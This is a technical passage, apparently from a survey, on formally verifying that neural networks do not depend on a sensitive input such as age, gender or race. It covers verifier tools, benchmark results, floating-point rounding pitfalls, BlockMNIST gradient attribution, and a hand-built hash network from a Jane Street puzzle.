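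In the small network, we can split the proof into two cases at x2 = 0. If x2 is at least 0, then ReLU(x2) = x2 and ReLU(−x2) = 0, so the x2 part is x2 − 0 − x2 = 0. If x2 is at most 0, then ReLU(x2) = 0 and ReLU(−x2) = −x2, so the x2 part is 0 + x2 − x2 = 0. Splitting x2′ the same way gives four combinations, and the difference is exactly 0 in each. The network therefore ignores x2 on [−1, 1] for every value of x1.

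All four combinations are necessary, including the two in which x2 and x2′ have opposite signs. A model that approves everyone with x2 above 0 and refuses everyone else depends on x2, but we would find no difference if we compared x2 and x2′ only when both lie in the same half. Splitting a shared input such as x1 doesn't cause this problem, because both copies always land in the same part.

The position of the split also matters. Halving [−1, 1] splits it at 0, but if x2 ranged from −1 to 2, repeated halving would never split exactly at 0. The part containing 0 would shrink and the bound would approach 0 without reaching it, so the verifier could prove non-dependence within any positive tolerance but not for δ = 0. Splitting on whether a node is on or off avoids this, because the verifier can then treat that node exactly in each part.

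### Working backward from the decision

For each decision, Urban and colleagues work backward through the network to find the region of inputs that leads to it, then delete the sensitive feature from the region's description. If the shortened descriptions for two different decisions overlap, the feature can change the decision.

Suppose a lender refuses amounts above 10,000 to applicants over 60 and approves everyone else. Dropping age leaves a refused region of amounts above 10,000 and an approved region of all amounts. The two regions overlap above 10,000, so age can affect the decision there. Looking for an overlap already compares applicants who differ only in age, so this method needs no twin network.

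To do this exactly, the analysis may have to follow every pattern of on and off nodes, and four hidden nodes have 16 patterns. Urban and colleagues therefore start with a quick forward pass that uses simple limits to split the domain along the non-sensitive inputs until each part either leads to a single decision or has at most U nodes whose state is unknown. If a part reaches a minimum width L without meeting either condition, the analysis leaves it out.

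Their toy credit network has four hidden nodes and requested amounts scaled from 0 to 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, the forward pass splits the amounts at 0.5 and 0.75:

- Up to 0.5, three nodes are always on.
- Between 0.5 and 0.75, two of those three are always on.
- Above 0.75, too many nodes remain unknown, and the part is already at the minimum width.

The first two parts can share a backward pass that assumes only the two common nodes are on. This pass proves that age never matters for amounts up to 0.5 and shows that it does matter for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, the 21% of the input space mentioned in the first section. A larger U or a smaller L could extend the analysis to amounts above 0.75.

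The backward pass describes regions as polyhedra (flat-faced shapes) and keeps a separate polyhedron for each case. This makes it exact for ReLU networks on the parts it covers. With smooth activation functions, it can only enclose the regions, so it may report an overlap that doesn't exist. The percentages are also less exact than the proofs, because Urban and colleagues' tool, Libra, measures the box around each affected region, which can be larger than the region.

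### Removing nodes before solving

Biswas and Rajan use an exact solver but give it smaller networks. Their tool, Fairify, divides each feature's range into chunks of limited width and treats each combination of chunks as a separate problem. Many nodes never switch on within such a small part of the domain, so Fairify can leave them out of the network it gives the solver.

Fairify finds some of these nodes by calculating the largest input each node can receive. It multiplies positive weights by the upper limits of the values from the previous layer and negative weights by the lower limits, then adds the bias. If the total is 0 or less, the node always outputs 0, so removing it changes nothing. For x2 between 0 and 1, this step would remove ReLU(−x2) from the small network. Fairify then uses short solver queries, one node at a time, to find more nodes that always output 0.

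If the solver still can't finish in time, Fairify also removes nodes that are *probably* always off. It runs the network on 1,000 random inputs and removes the nodes that never switch on and have unusually small values for their layer. This can change the network's decisions, so a proof for the pruned network is not a proof for the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned version instead, but pruning produces a different network for each part of the domain, so the deployed system would have to select the right one for each applicant. The developer should also rerun any counterexample from a pruned network on the original.

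The verifier must not split the named feature's range into chunks unless it also compares values from different chunks. Fairify's published algorithm does not explicitly exempt the named feature from splitting, so an auditor should set the maximum chunk width above that feature's range.

The auditor can also restrict the query to a target group, such as people in sales who work more than 50 hours a week, or let other inputs differ slightly, such as age by up to five years. Allowing these differences makes the requirement stricter, because the network must then give both members of more pairs the same decision.

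### Comparing two ranges of scores

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, replace the exact solver with bound propagation. They illustrate their method with a network for hiring decisions. Its inputs are an interview score x1 from 1 to 5, gender x2 (0 for female and 1 for male) and years of experience x3 from 0 to 5. The network computes

0.2·ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.2x3) − ReLU(−0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3)

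and hires anyone with a score above 0. There are 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs that differ only in gender.

Over the whole domain, FairQuant computes a score range of −0.2 to 2.64 for women and −0.8 to 2.368 for men. Both ranges include 0, so they don't show whether the two members of any pair get the same decision. To choose which input to split, the algorithm multiplies the width of each input's range by the largest estimated slope of the score with respect to that input. This gives 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so it splits the interview score.

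For interview scores of 4 and 5, the new ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. The network hires everyone in this part, which certifies 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%. The next split certifies the six pairs with an interview score of 3, bringing the total to 18 pairs, or 60%.

Calculating all 60 scores shows that 24 of the 30 pairs receive the same decision, so 60% is a correct lower limit. One of the six failures is a woman and a man who both have an interview score of 1 and no experience. The woman scores 0.4 and is hired, while the man scores exactly 0 and is not. The condition printed in the Fairify paper would miss this pair.

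In larger domains, FairQuant stops splitting a part after a fixed number of splits, 20 in the published experiments. From the fifteenth split onward, it also tests up to ten random pairs in each undecided part and stops splitting that part if it finds a counterexample. It counts a part as unfair only if the bounds prove that *every* pair in it receives different decisions. Finally, it reports the certified, unfair and undecided shares of the domain.

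FairQuant certifies a part only if everyone in it, from both groups, receives the same decision. It therefore can't certify a part that contains the boundary between approval and refusal, even if the network ignores the feature. Suppose the small network approves scores of at least 1, x1 runs from 0 to 10, and x2 is −1 or 1. The score always equals x1. Repeated halving never splits x1 exactly at 1, so one part always stays undecided. Its size shrinks towards zero, which is enough for a claim about a share of applicants but not about all of them. A verifier that compares the copies pair by pair avoids this problem because it can prove that their scores are equal on both sides of the boundary.

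### Robustness and non-dependence

Most neural-network verifiers check local robustness, which means that small changes to one known input don't change the predicted class. Kim and colleagues explain that such a query doesn't fit non-dependence because covering all applicants would require enlarging one applicant's neighborhood until it contained the whole domain. The claim would then be that everyone receives the same decision.

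A local query works for one applicant if only the named feature can vary. Robustness software can also check the global claim if we give it the twin as its network. Kim and colleagues did this with α-β-CROWN, a leading robustness verifier, which found counterexamples within seconds. But it gives one answer for the whole query, so it stops at the first counterexample and doesn't show how many pairs are unaffected.

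Global robustness is closer to non-dependence. Fukuda and colleagues define it over a box of inputs: if two records in the box differ by at most ε in every input, their outputs must differ by at most δ. If each input can have its own limit, non-dependence is the special case where the limit is the full width of the range for the named feature and 0 for every other input. Khedr and Shoukry describe this case for decisions. A single ε for all inputs can't express it, because a value large enough to cover the named feature's range would let the other inputs vary too.

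A proof with a single small ε still gives a weak certificate. If ε = 0.001 and the feature's range has length 1, we can cross the range in 1,000 steps. Each step changes the score by at most δ, so the feature changes it by at most 1,000δ in total.

The simplest form of the global requirement is too strict for decisions. If every pair of nearby inputs must have the same class, then all inputs in the box must have the same class, because a chain of small steps connects any two of them. Non-dependence avoids this because the steps can change only the named feature, so applicants who differ in other features can still receive different decisions.

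Khedr and Shoukry also use the twin during training, by penalizing an upper bound on the difference between the copies' scores. They state that the trained network is certified if this bound reaches 0. But their derivation drops the condition that the two people be similar, so the bound covers every pair of people in the domain and can reach 0 only if the network gives everyone the same score. The penalty may still make a network fairer, but the certificate has to come from running the verifier afterwards, as they recommend for networks whose bound stays above 0.

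### Tracking the difference between the copies

A general verifier relaxes the two copies separately, even though they have the same weights and almost the same inputs. Suppose x1 in the small network runs from −1 to 1, so the node ReLU(x1) can be active or inactive. In each copy, the verifier bounds this node between two lines 1/2 apart. This adds 1/2 to the bound on the difference, although the true contribution is zero because both copies compute the same number.

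*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by also tracking the difference. Its tool, TwoSafe, represents sets of values as zonotopes. Each point in a zonotope is a center plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A linear layer transforms a zonotope exactly, but each node that can switch adds a generator to cover the error from its relaxation.

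TwoSafe propagates one zonotope for each copy and a third for the difference between them. A linear layer multiplies the difference by its weights, and the biases cancel. If the two copies' inputs to a ReLU node differ by d, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and d. A node that depends only on shared inputs therefore contributes no difference at all. Athavale and colleagues demonstrate this with two copies of ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) that receive identical inputs. Subtracting the separate zonotopes gives a range of −1 to 1, whereas the zonotope for the difference gives exactly 0. (With the tighter lines used earlier, subtraction would give −1/2 to 1/2, which is still not 0.)

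The copies' inputs must be neither completely tied together nor completely free. For an input with center c and half-width r that may differ by up to ε between the copies, TwoSafe uses

x = c + (r − ε/2)·p + (ε/2)·q

x′ = c + (r − ε/2)·p + (ε/2)·q′,

where p, q and q′ each range from −1 to 1. The copies share p, while q and q′ are independent. At ε = 0, x and x′ are always equal, as a shared input requires. At ε = 2r, they can take any two values in the range, as the named feature requires. Athavale and colleagues state their lemma only for values strictly between these limits, but the formulas also give the right pairs at both ends. To refine a bound, the algorithm halves the range of p, q or q′ instead of splitting both copies' inputs at the same place, so it never loses a permitted pair.

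Tracking the difference removes errors caused by shared inputs but not those caused by the named feature. In the small network on [−1, 1], let d = x2 − x2′, with d > 0. The difference in ReLU(x2) lies between 0 and d, the difference in ReLU(−x2) lies between −d and 0, and the difference in ReLU(x2 + 1) is d. Together, these ranges allow a change of up to d in either direction. Since d can be as large as 2, the resulting bound is 2, which is looser than the bound of 1 from the separate limits. TwoSafe therefore uses all three zonotopes in its final check and may still have to split the problem.

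TwoSafe checks decisions and is mainly meant to prove a form of global robustness that exempts low-confidence predictions. In the symmetric version, a change of class counts as a violation only if the network is confident in both predictions. With a confidence limit of 80%, a network could approve an applicant with 95% confidence, refuse the same applicant with 60% confidence when the recorded sex is changed, and still pass. That would be acceptable only if someone reviewed the low-confidence cases. Setting the limit to 50% for both predictions removes the exemption.

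### Splitting on the difference

Fukuda and colleagues apply the same idea to branch and bound. Their tool, SABRE, from August 2026, splits on which copy has the larger input at a node, rather than on whether the node is on or off. In a tiny example network, splitting on whether one node was on or off bounded the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15. Splitting on which copy had the larger input at that node narrowed the range to between −0.067 and 0.15.

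Which node the algorithm splits strongly affects the running time. Trying every node would mean solving a separate problem for each. SABRE instead uses the dual of its linear program, a related problem whose value also bounds the output difference. The dual has a separate term for each node, and the algorithm uses these terms to estimate which split would tighten the bound most.

Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that SABRE can't settle every case. The sign of x2 − x2′ doesn't determine the sign of x2 or x2′. In the small network on [−1, 1], the lines around ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2) therefore remain, and the bound stays above 0 even after SABRE has split on every difference. To prove exact non-dependence, an auditor would have to add ordinary splits on the nodes' states.

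### Additive networks

Some architectures make the proof much easier. An additive network has a separate subnetwork for each input and adds up their outputs:

F(x) = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn).

If two records differ only in xj, all the other terms cancel and the scores differ by fj(xj) − fj(xj′). The score therefore does not depend on xj over a box exactly when fj is constant on the box's range of xj. The smallest valid tolerance is the maximum of fj minus its minimum over that range, so the verifier only needs to analyze a function of one variable.

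The small network is additive, with f2(x2) = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) − ReLU(x2 + 1) and b = 1. Because f2 is linear between the points where its nodes switch, −1 and 0, we only need to evaluate it at −1, 0 and 1 to cover [−1, 1]. It equals −1 at all three points, so it is constant on this interval and the score does not depend on x2. Extending the domain to [−3, 1] requires one more evaluation, f2(−3) = −3, so the smallest valid tolerance there is 2. A deeper subnetwork can have many more switching points, but a verifier can still bound its output while varying only one input.

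Whether a feature can change a decision also depends on the other subnetworks, because their total determines how close a person is to the threshold. This is easy to check if the other inputs vary continuously over a box and the range of each subnetwork is known, but it can be hard if the other inputs are binary. The same is true of the perceptrons in the theory section, which are also additive models.

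Purely additive networks can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters more at a low income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that also have components for groups of inputs. The twin used to check such a network for non-dependence on xj needs only the components that take xj as an input, since the rest cancel. If there are few of these components and each has few inputs, the twin can be much smaller than two copies of the whole network.

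The verifier should still analyze the relevant components together, because their changes can cancel out. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no inputs, in which one component depends on x1 and x2 and another on x2 and x3. When x1 and x3 are both 1, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the first component from −2 to 3 and lowers the second from 3 to −2, so the total stays at 1. Limiting each component's change separately and adding the limits would allow the total to change by 10.

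## Formal proof: what it has found in trained networks

Researchers have mostly run these verifiers on networks that receive the sensitive feature as an input, and almost every network they tested used it for at least some inputs. Biswas and Rajan ran Fairify on 25 classifiers that predict whether a bank's client will accept an offer, whether a borrower is a good risk, or whether someone earns more than $50,000. According to Zhang and Sun, Fairify found counterexamples for 19 of them, left 6 undecided and certified none.

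### Counterexamples in every network

Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on the same 25 networks and on seven of their own, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They also reran Fairify for comparison. They allowed each tool 30 minutes per network on a computer with two processors and 4 GB of memory. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, and Fairify in 20. The table shows how much of the input domain each tool proved unaffected by the named feature.

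| Networks | Feature | Hidden neurons | Proved by FairQuant | Proved by Fairify | FairQuant's longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for bank marketing | age | 18 to 300 | 84% to 96% | 1% to 77% | 71 seconds |
| 5 for credit risk | age | 9 to 124 | 33% to 99.8% | 0% to 99% | 32 seconds |
| 12 for income | gender | 10 to 200 | 19% to 91% | under 1% | 8 minutes |
| 7 for reoffending | race | 24 to 10,000 | 97% to 98% | 0% to 80% | 101 seconds |

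We should expect the counterexamples because ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and does nothing to keep the response to a particular input at zero. If changing the feature moves the score even slightly for people near the threshold, some of them will get a different decision. A network trained in the usual way with the feature left in will therefore rarely pass a test that allows no exceptions anywhere in a large domain. But we learn little from a failure about how much the feature matters. One credit network failed the test even though FairQuant proved that age makes no difference in 99.8% of the domain.

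A high percentage can also have a trivial cause, since a network that gave everyone the same decision would score 100%. The two credit networks with more than 99% proved were the least accurate of the five, at 70.7% and 69.3%.

The unproved part may still be fair. FairQuant counts a region as unfair only if every pair in it gets two different decisions, and it found no such region in the original 25 networks. For the income network with 19% proved, we therefore know only that gender affects the decision for somewhere between a tiny fraction and 81% of the domain. No run took more than eight minutes of its 30-minute limit, so Kim and colleagues could have let FairQuant split the domain further and probably narrowed this range.

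Showing that a network fails to ignore the specified features takes much less computation than measuring its failures. The robustness verifier α,β-CROWN showed this within seconds in Kim and colleagues' test of a merged network.

### Share of the domain and share of people

FairQuant reports percentages of possible input combinations, not of people. One of the credit networks has over 435 trillion possible inputs, while its data set describes 1,000 people. FairQuant proved that age does not affect the network's decision for 58% of the possible inputs, but that 58% could include all 1,000 people or none of them. Kim and colleagues assume that every value in a feature's range is equally likely, and note that the method could use a realistic distribution instead.

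Counting regions can mislead even more. Fairify divided the same domain into 201 regions and found a counterexample in 194 of them, or 97%. It stops at the first counterexample in each region, so it found only 194 failures among 435 trillion inputs, and the 97% doesn't measure how often the network fails.

The reoffending networks have the opposite problem, because their domain is tiny. Each counterexample accounts for 0.16% of it, which implies only 625 pairs to compare. Depending on the network, 11 to 17 of those pairs receive different decisions when race changes. FairQuant took 101 seconds to establish this for the network with 10,000 hidden neurons, but an auditor could get the same answer by running the network 1,250 times. The result is correct, but it doesn't show that FairQuant can handle a network of that size on a large domain.

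An auditor needs records of people to learn how many people a feature affects. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, drew such records from the data for the original 25 networks and changed the feature at random. Changing age altered none of the sampled decisions on one bank network and 0.88% on another, even though FairQuant had left more of the domain undecided for the first network (13%) than for the second (3.6%).

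### Searching for counterexamples path by path

Huang, Hong and Yu mainly wanted to find counterexamples. They started from PyCT, a program that runs the network on one record and logs which ReLU nodes are on and which are off. It then uses a solver to find a value of the named feature that would switch one of those nodes, runs the network on the changed record, and repeats until the decision changes or nothing is left to try.

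Starting from 1,500 records, PyCT found counterexamples in 23 of the 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify. The 23 included four bank networks in which random changes to age had altered no decisions. PyCT probably succeeded there because a solver can pick exactly the value that crosses the threshold. It found no counterexamples in the other two networks, both for credit, after more than 14 hours on each. This doesn't prove that none exist, because PyCT searches only around the records it starts from, and it missed a counterexample that Fairify had found in one of the two.

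PyFair applies the same search to a twin network, so it can also vary the other inputs and isn't limited to particular records. Huang and colleagues used it on three income networks that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias. Retraining had cut the share of sampled decisions that changed from 9.3% to between 1.0% and 2.6%, but PyFair still found a counterexample in each network after four to seven hours.

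If PyFair explores every path without finding a counterexample, the result is a proof. To test this, Huang and colleagues took the five credit networks and set every weight on age to zero, so all five ignored age by construction. Within 30 minutes, PyFair proved this for the two smallest networks, which have 9 and 10 hidden neurons. It ran out of time on the other three, which have between 50 and 124. An auditor could have certified all five immediately by seeing that the first-layer weights on age were zero, so it makes sense to check those weights before running a verifier.

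### How large a network verifiers can handle

Claims that compare two runs over a whole domain have so far been proved only for small networks. Athavale and colleagues report that the previous tool for their version of global robustness had handled networks with at most 15 ReLU nodes. Their tool, TwoSafe, proved claims about a network that recognizes activities such as walking and standing from sensor readings, with 500 ReLU nodes and 561 inputs. Some of these proofs took less than two seconds.

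The claims are narrow. They cover only changes of at most 0.001 to each input, on a scale from −1 to 1, and exclude predictions below a chosen level of confidence. When Athavale and colleagues raised the permitted change to 0.01 and required only 60% confidence in both predictions, TwoSafe found a counterexample. On a collision-avoidance network with 300 nodes and a permitted change of 0.001, the stricter version of the property took three minutes to prove at 99% confidence and almost two hours at 70%, while the attempt at 60% exceeded the two-hour limit.

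These results do not certify that the activity network ignores any of its sensors. As a reading moves from −1 to 1, the network may make low-confidence predictions, for which the class is allowed to change. No published experiment varies one input over its whole range while holding the others fixed.

Verifiers handle much larger networks when the claim concerns small changes to a single known input. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 13 tools tried to prove or refute 3,373 claims in the main track. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 92%. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks, including two from a smaller second track.

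| Network | Parameters | What each claim covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | small changes to one photo | 18 of 18 |
| Residual image classifier | 3.6 million | small changes to one photo | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small changes to one photo | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | small changes to one photo | 123 of 200 |
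| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | rewordings of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance, "isomorphic" | about 13,000 | a relation between two runs | 50 of 50 |
| Collision avoidance, "monotonic" | about 13,000 | a relation between two runs | 50 of 50, all by counterexample |

The claims about large networks in the table are all local robustness claims. A vendor who cites the VGG-16 result to show that a classifier ignores picture backgrounds would be citing proofs about 18 separate cases. Architecture matters as well as size, since the transformers were harder to verify than a network with almost 2,000 times as many parameters.

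The two relational benchmarks come closer to testing non-dependence, although Ladner and colleagues don't describe them in detail. Judging by its name, the monotonic one tests whether an output always moves in one direction as an input increases, which requires comparing two runs of the same network. Both use a network with only five inputs. They need a new file format, introduced in 2026, because the contest's older format could not express claims about several runs. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests whether a network ignores a named input across that input's whole range.

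The contest also shows why a verifier's answer can't yet serve as a certificate. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while no other tool managed more than 123. Under the rules, a claimed proof is accepted unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, and this benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. ACT may be much better at this task, or some of its proofs may be wrong. Researchers also test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. Across the main track, the judges recorded 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organizers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which a regulator would also need.

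### Rounding in the running program

Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while deployed networks usually use 32-bit floating-point numbers or shorter ones. Each operation rounds its result, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

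Rounding can also break a proof of non-dependence. The previous section proved that the small network ignores x2 between −1 and 1. Take an applicant with x1 = 1 − 2^−24, the largest 32-bit number below 1, and an approval threshold of 1. Suppose the program adds the terms from left to right:

- At x2 = 0, the program computes x1 − 1 + 1, which it can do exactly. The score stays just below 1, and the applicant is refused.
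- At x2 = 1, the program first computes x1 + 1. The exact answer is 2 − 2^−24, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds up to 2. The program then subtracts 2 and adds 1, so the score is exactly 1 and the applicant is approved.

The proof is correct, but the running program has a counterexample. If the program added the x2 terms together before adding x1, these two scores would be equal.

A tolerance can account for rounding error. If the program's score is always within e of the exact score, and a proof shows that the feature changes the exact score by at most δ, then the feature changes the program's score by at most δ + 2e. But rounding can still reverse the decision for someone whose exact score is within e of the threshold.

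A zero column avoids the problem because multiplying any finite number by zero gives exactly zero in floating-point arithmetic, and adding zero doesn't change a sum. Converting the weights to a shorter number format also leaves zeros as zeros, but non-zero weights that cancelled before the conversion may no longer cancel.

### Verifying the arithmetic that runs

An alternative is to verify the program itself. Manino and colleagues collected 912 verification problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on them. On average, a verifier gave the right answer for 11% of the problems and a wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as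 tanh barely helped.

Counterexamples remain valid after the change of arithmetic more often than these results might suggest. For part of the collection, Manino and colleagues translated networks and claims from an earlier verification contest into C and reran the known counterexamples. The violation no longer occurred for only 2 of 208 refuted claims, which they dropped. We can't infer from this how many *proofs* would remain valid, since a proof has to hold for every input, including those closest to the threshold.

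The 2026 contest tightened its rules for the same reason. Judges now run every proposed counterexample in a fixed version of standard software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on other software. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor. This is closer to what a deployed system needs, although the certificate should still specify the software and number format it covers.

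### Preprocessing and later training

A proof about the network doesn't cover the code that prepares its inputs, so an auditor has to read that code too, as with a zero column. The proof also covers the feature only in its prepared form. Kim and colleagues reduced age to two values for the bank and credit networks, and race to white and non-white, so their results cover only switches between the two values of each feature.

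After rescaling, a real person's data can fall outside the range covered by the proof. Suppose a lender rescales ages 18 to 75 to values of x2 from −1 to 1. A 16-year-old then has x2 = −1.07, and the small network lowers that applicant's score by 0.07 even though the proof for −1 to 1 is correct. The deployed system should reject such inputs or send them to a person. Huang and colleagues add that the valid ranges and categories in the verifier's query have to be in the same rescaled form.

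Like a zero-column certificate, a proof no longer holds after fine-tuning (further training of a finished network on new data). Fine-tuning may also make the zero column nonzero. The gradient for a first-layer weight is the feature's value multiplied by an error signal from the node, so a zero weight can have a nonzero gradient. With a feature value of 1, an error signal of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.01, a single step changes the weight from 0 to −0.005, and the network may start responding to the feature again.

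A developer can prevent this by excluding the column from training, so that its weights stay at zero. The network then keeps ignoring the feature even if the other weights change, provided the feature has no other route to the output. If a proof relies on non-zero weights cancelling out, changes to those weights can invalidate it. In either case, the certificate should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the weight file, so that an auditor can confirm the network in use is the one that was checked.

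## Experiments in which the right answer is known

An ordinary trained network is a poor test of an auditing method because nobody knows beforehand whether the network ignores the feature. The method can give false assurance, by reporting that a network ignores a feature that can change the output, or raise a false alarm, by reporting dependence where there is none. To measure either error, researchers need networks or data built so that they already know whether the output depends on the feature.

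### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether the pixels with the largest derivatives, or gradients, are the ones that matter for a prediction. They first took real photographs, kept only the pixels with the largest gradients or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on what was left. For standard residual networks, when they kept less than 40% of the pixels, those with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy. This result was hard to interpret because nobody knew which pixels the original networks had used.

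They therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset of images that each consist of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the null block left the predicted class unchanged for almost every image. Yet in all 40 example images that Shah and colleagues show, the gradients of standard networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit. With adversarially trained networks, which also learn from images altered slightly to mislead them, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Across the test set, a significantly larger share of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block for standard networks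 than for adversarially trained ones.

When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit too. The researchers concluded that the gradients for one image also highlight places where other images have their digits, and called this feature leakage.

### Is the highlighted block a false alarm?

A version of BlockMNIST with two numbers per record is easier to analyze. One number is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other is 0. Either can come first. The score x1 + x2 has the right sign for every record. At (1, 0) its slope is 1 for both inputs, although the 0 carries no information about the class. This slope is correct because the score does depend on the second input. Changing the 0 to −0.5 halves the score, and changing it to −2 reverses the decision. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with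 one hidden layer, where the gradient can be equally large in every block that ever contains the signal and zero in blocks that never do.

A non-zero derivative shows that a network responds to a feature, not that the feature is informative. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) also draws this distinction. BlockMNIST guarantees only that the null block is uninformative, so highlighting that block is an error if the map is meant to show which features are informative, but not if it is meant to show which features the network responds to. Shah and colleagues also tried occlusion, which covers small patches of the image and measures how much the score changes. Occlusion highlighted the null block in standard networks too, so the networks' scores probably did respond to it. The blanking test missed this because it checked only the predicted class.

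The cleaner gradients of adversarially trained networks can give false assurance. In the two-number example, suppose we replace each input x with

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(−x − 1/2),

which is 0 whenever x is between −1/2 and 1/2. The score g(x1) + g(x2) still classifies every record correctly. At (1, 0) its slope is 2 for the informative input and 0 for the other, just as an auditor would hope. But changing x2 from 0 to −2 lowers the score from 1 to −2 and reverses the decision.

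Every accurate BlockMNIST network depends on both halves of the image. If the null block is on top, changing the lower digit from 0 to 1 has to change the predicted class, and the same is true with the halves swapped.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) draws a stronger conclusion from the contrast between the two types of network. It argues that the best possible classifier has zero gradient on the uninformative part of an image, and that robust networks behave similarly. The proof assumes that this part contributes equally to the gradient of each class's probability density, which can fail when the position of the signal varies. If we add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to both inputs in the two-number example, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of (x1 + x2)/σ². The best classifier responds equally to both inputs, because a lower x2 makes it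 more likely that the record was really (0, −1).

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, define feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artifacts. They try to correct it by editing one layer so that an image with the artifact produces the same internal values as a clean copy. Highlighted pixels alone don't establish that the network's decisions rely on them, though reducing the network's response to an artifact may still be worthwhile.

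The choice of known answer also matters in other tests of this type. In one task in *AttributionLab* (2023), the correct class is the color that covers the most pixels, and the correct contribution of every background pixel is 0. But repainting enough of the background in another color would change the class, so a contribution of 0 does not mean that the classifier ignores those pixels.

### A network that almost always outputs zero

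The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights as a puzzle and asked readers to work out what it does. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the example "vegetable dog", but it outputs 1 for "bitter lesson".

Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network* explains the design. The weights are whole numbers that the designers chose by hand. Most of the layers compute MD5, a hash function that turns any text into 16 random-looking bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The last two layers then compare each byte v with a stored target t by computing

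ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1).

This equals 1 if v = t and 0 for every other whole number. The final node adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, and a ReLU replaces negative totals with 0. The output is therefore 1 only if all 16 bytes match.

If we treat MD5's output as random, a random text matches with a probability of 1 in 2^128, so finding a non-zero output would take about 3.4 × 10^38 random trials on average, and three times as many for a 95% chance. At a billion trials per second, the average search would take about 10^22 years. If 3,000 random texts all gave 0, the paired-test limit of about 0.1% would be correct, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores its input.

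Gradients would give the same false assurance. For nearly every text the final total is negative, so the last ReLU outputs zero and every derivative is exactly zero. Even before that ReLU, the slopes of the three terms cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0) when a byte is well above its target and are all zero when it is well below.

Random sampling works much better if the auditor looks at the total before the last ReLU. A text that matches k bytes has a total of k − 15, although *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a solver's account of the puzzle, gives the total as −15 for every text except the answer. About 6% of random texts should match at least one byte, so fifty random texts would expose the dependence about 96% of the time.

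### How solvers found the answer

Jane Street describes how a university student named Alex solved the puzzle. Jane Street had suggested starting with the last two layers, and from these Alex could tell that the network compares 16 bytes with a stored value. He then tried to compute a matching input by integer programming, but the solver didn't finish, even after he reduced the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. A logical solver reduced it to 20,000 variables and then made no more progress. These exact methods gave no answer, which is less misleading than the false assurance from sampling and gradients.

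Alex then guessed that the network was computing a hash function, partly because the pattern of layer widths repeated exactly 32 times. He ran some texts through the network, compared the values in its second-to-last layer with the results of common hash functions, and found that they matched MD5. He could now search for the answer with an ordinary MD5 program, without running the network. Pairs of words from a list of the 10,000 most common ones didn't work, but a longer list did.

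The search succeeded only because the designers had chosen two lowercase English words and left hints that they had. If they had stored 16 random bytes instead, some text would almost certainly still produce a 1, because there are far more than 2^128 possible texts, but nobody would know a practical way to find one.

Alex also discovered that the network computes MD5 incorrectly for texts longer than 32 characters. The designers hadn't known about this bug, so even people who build a network by hand should check that it does what they intended.

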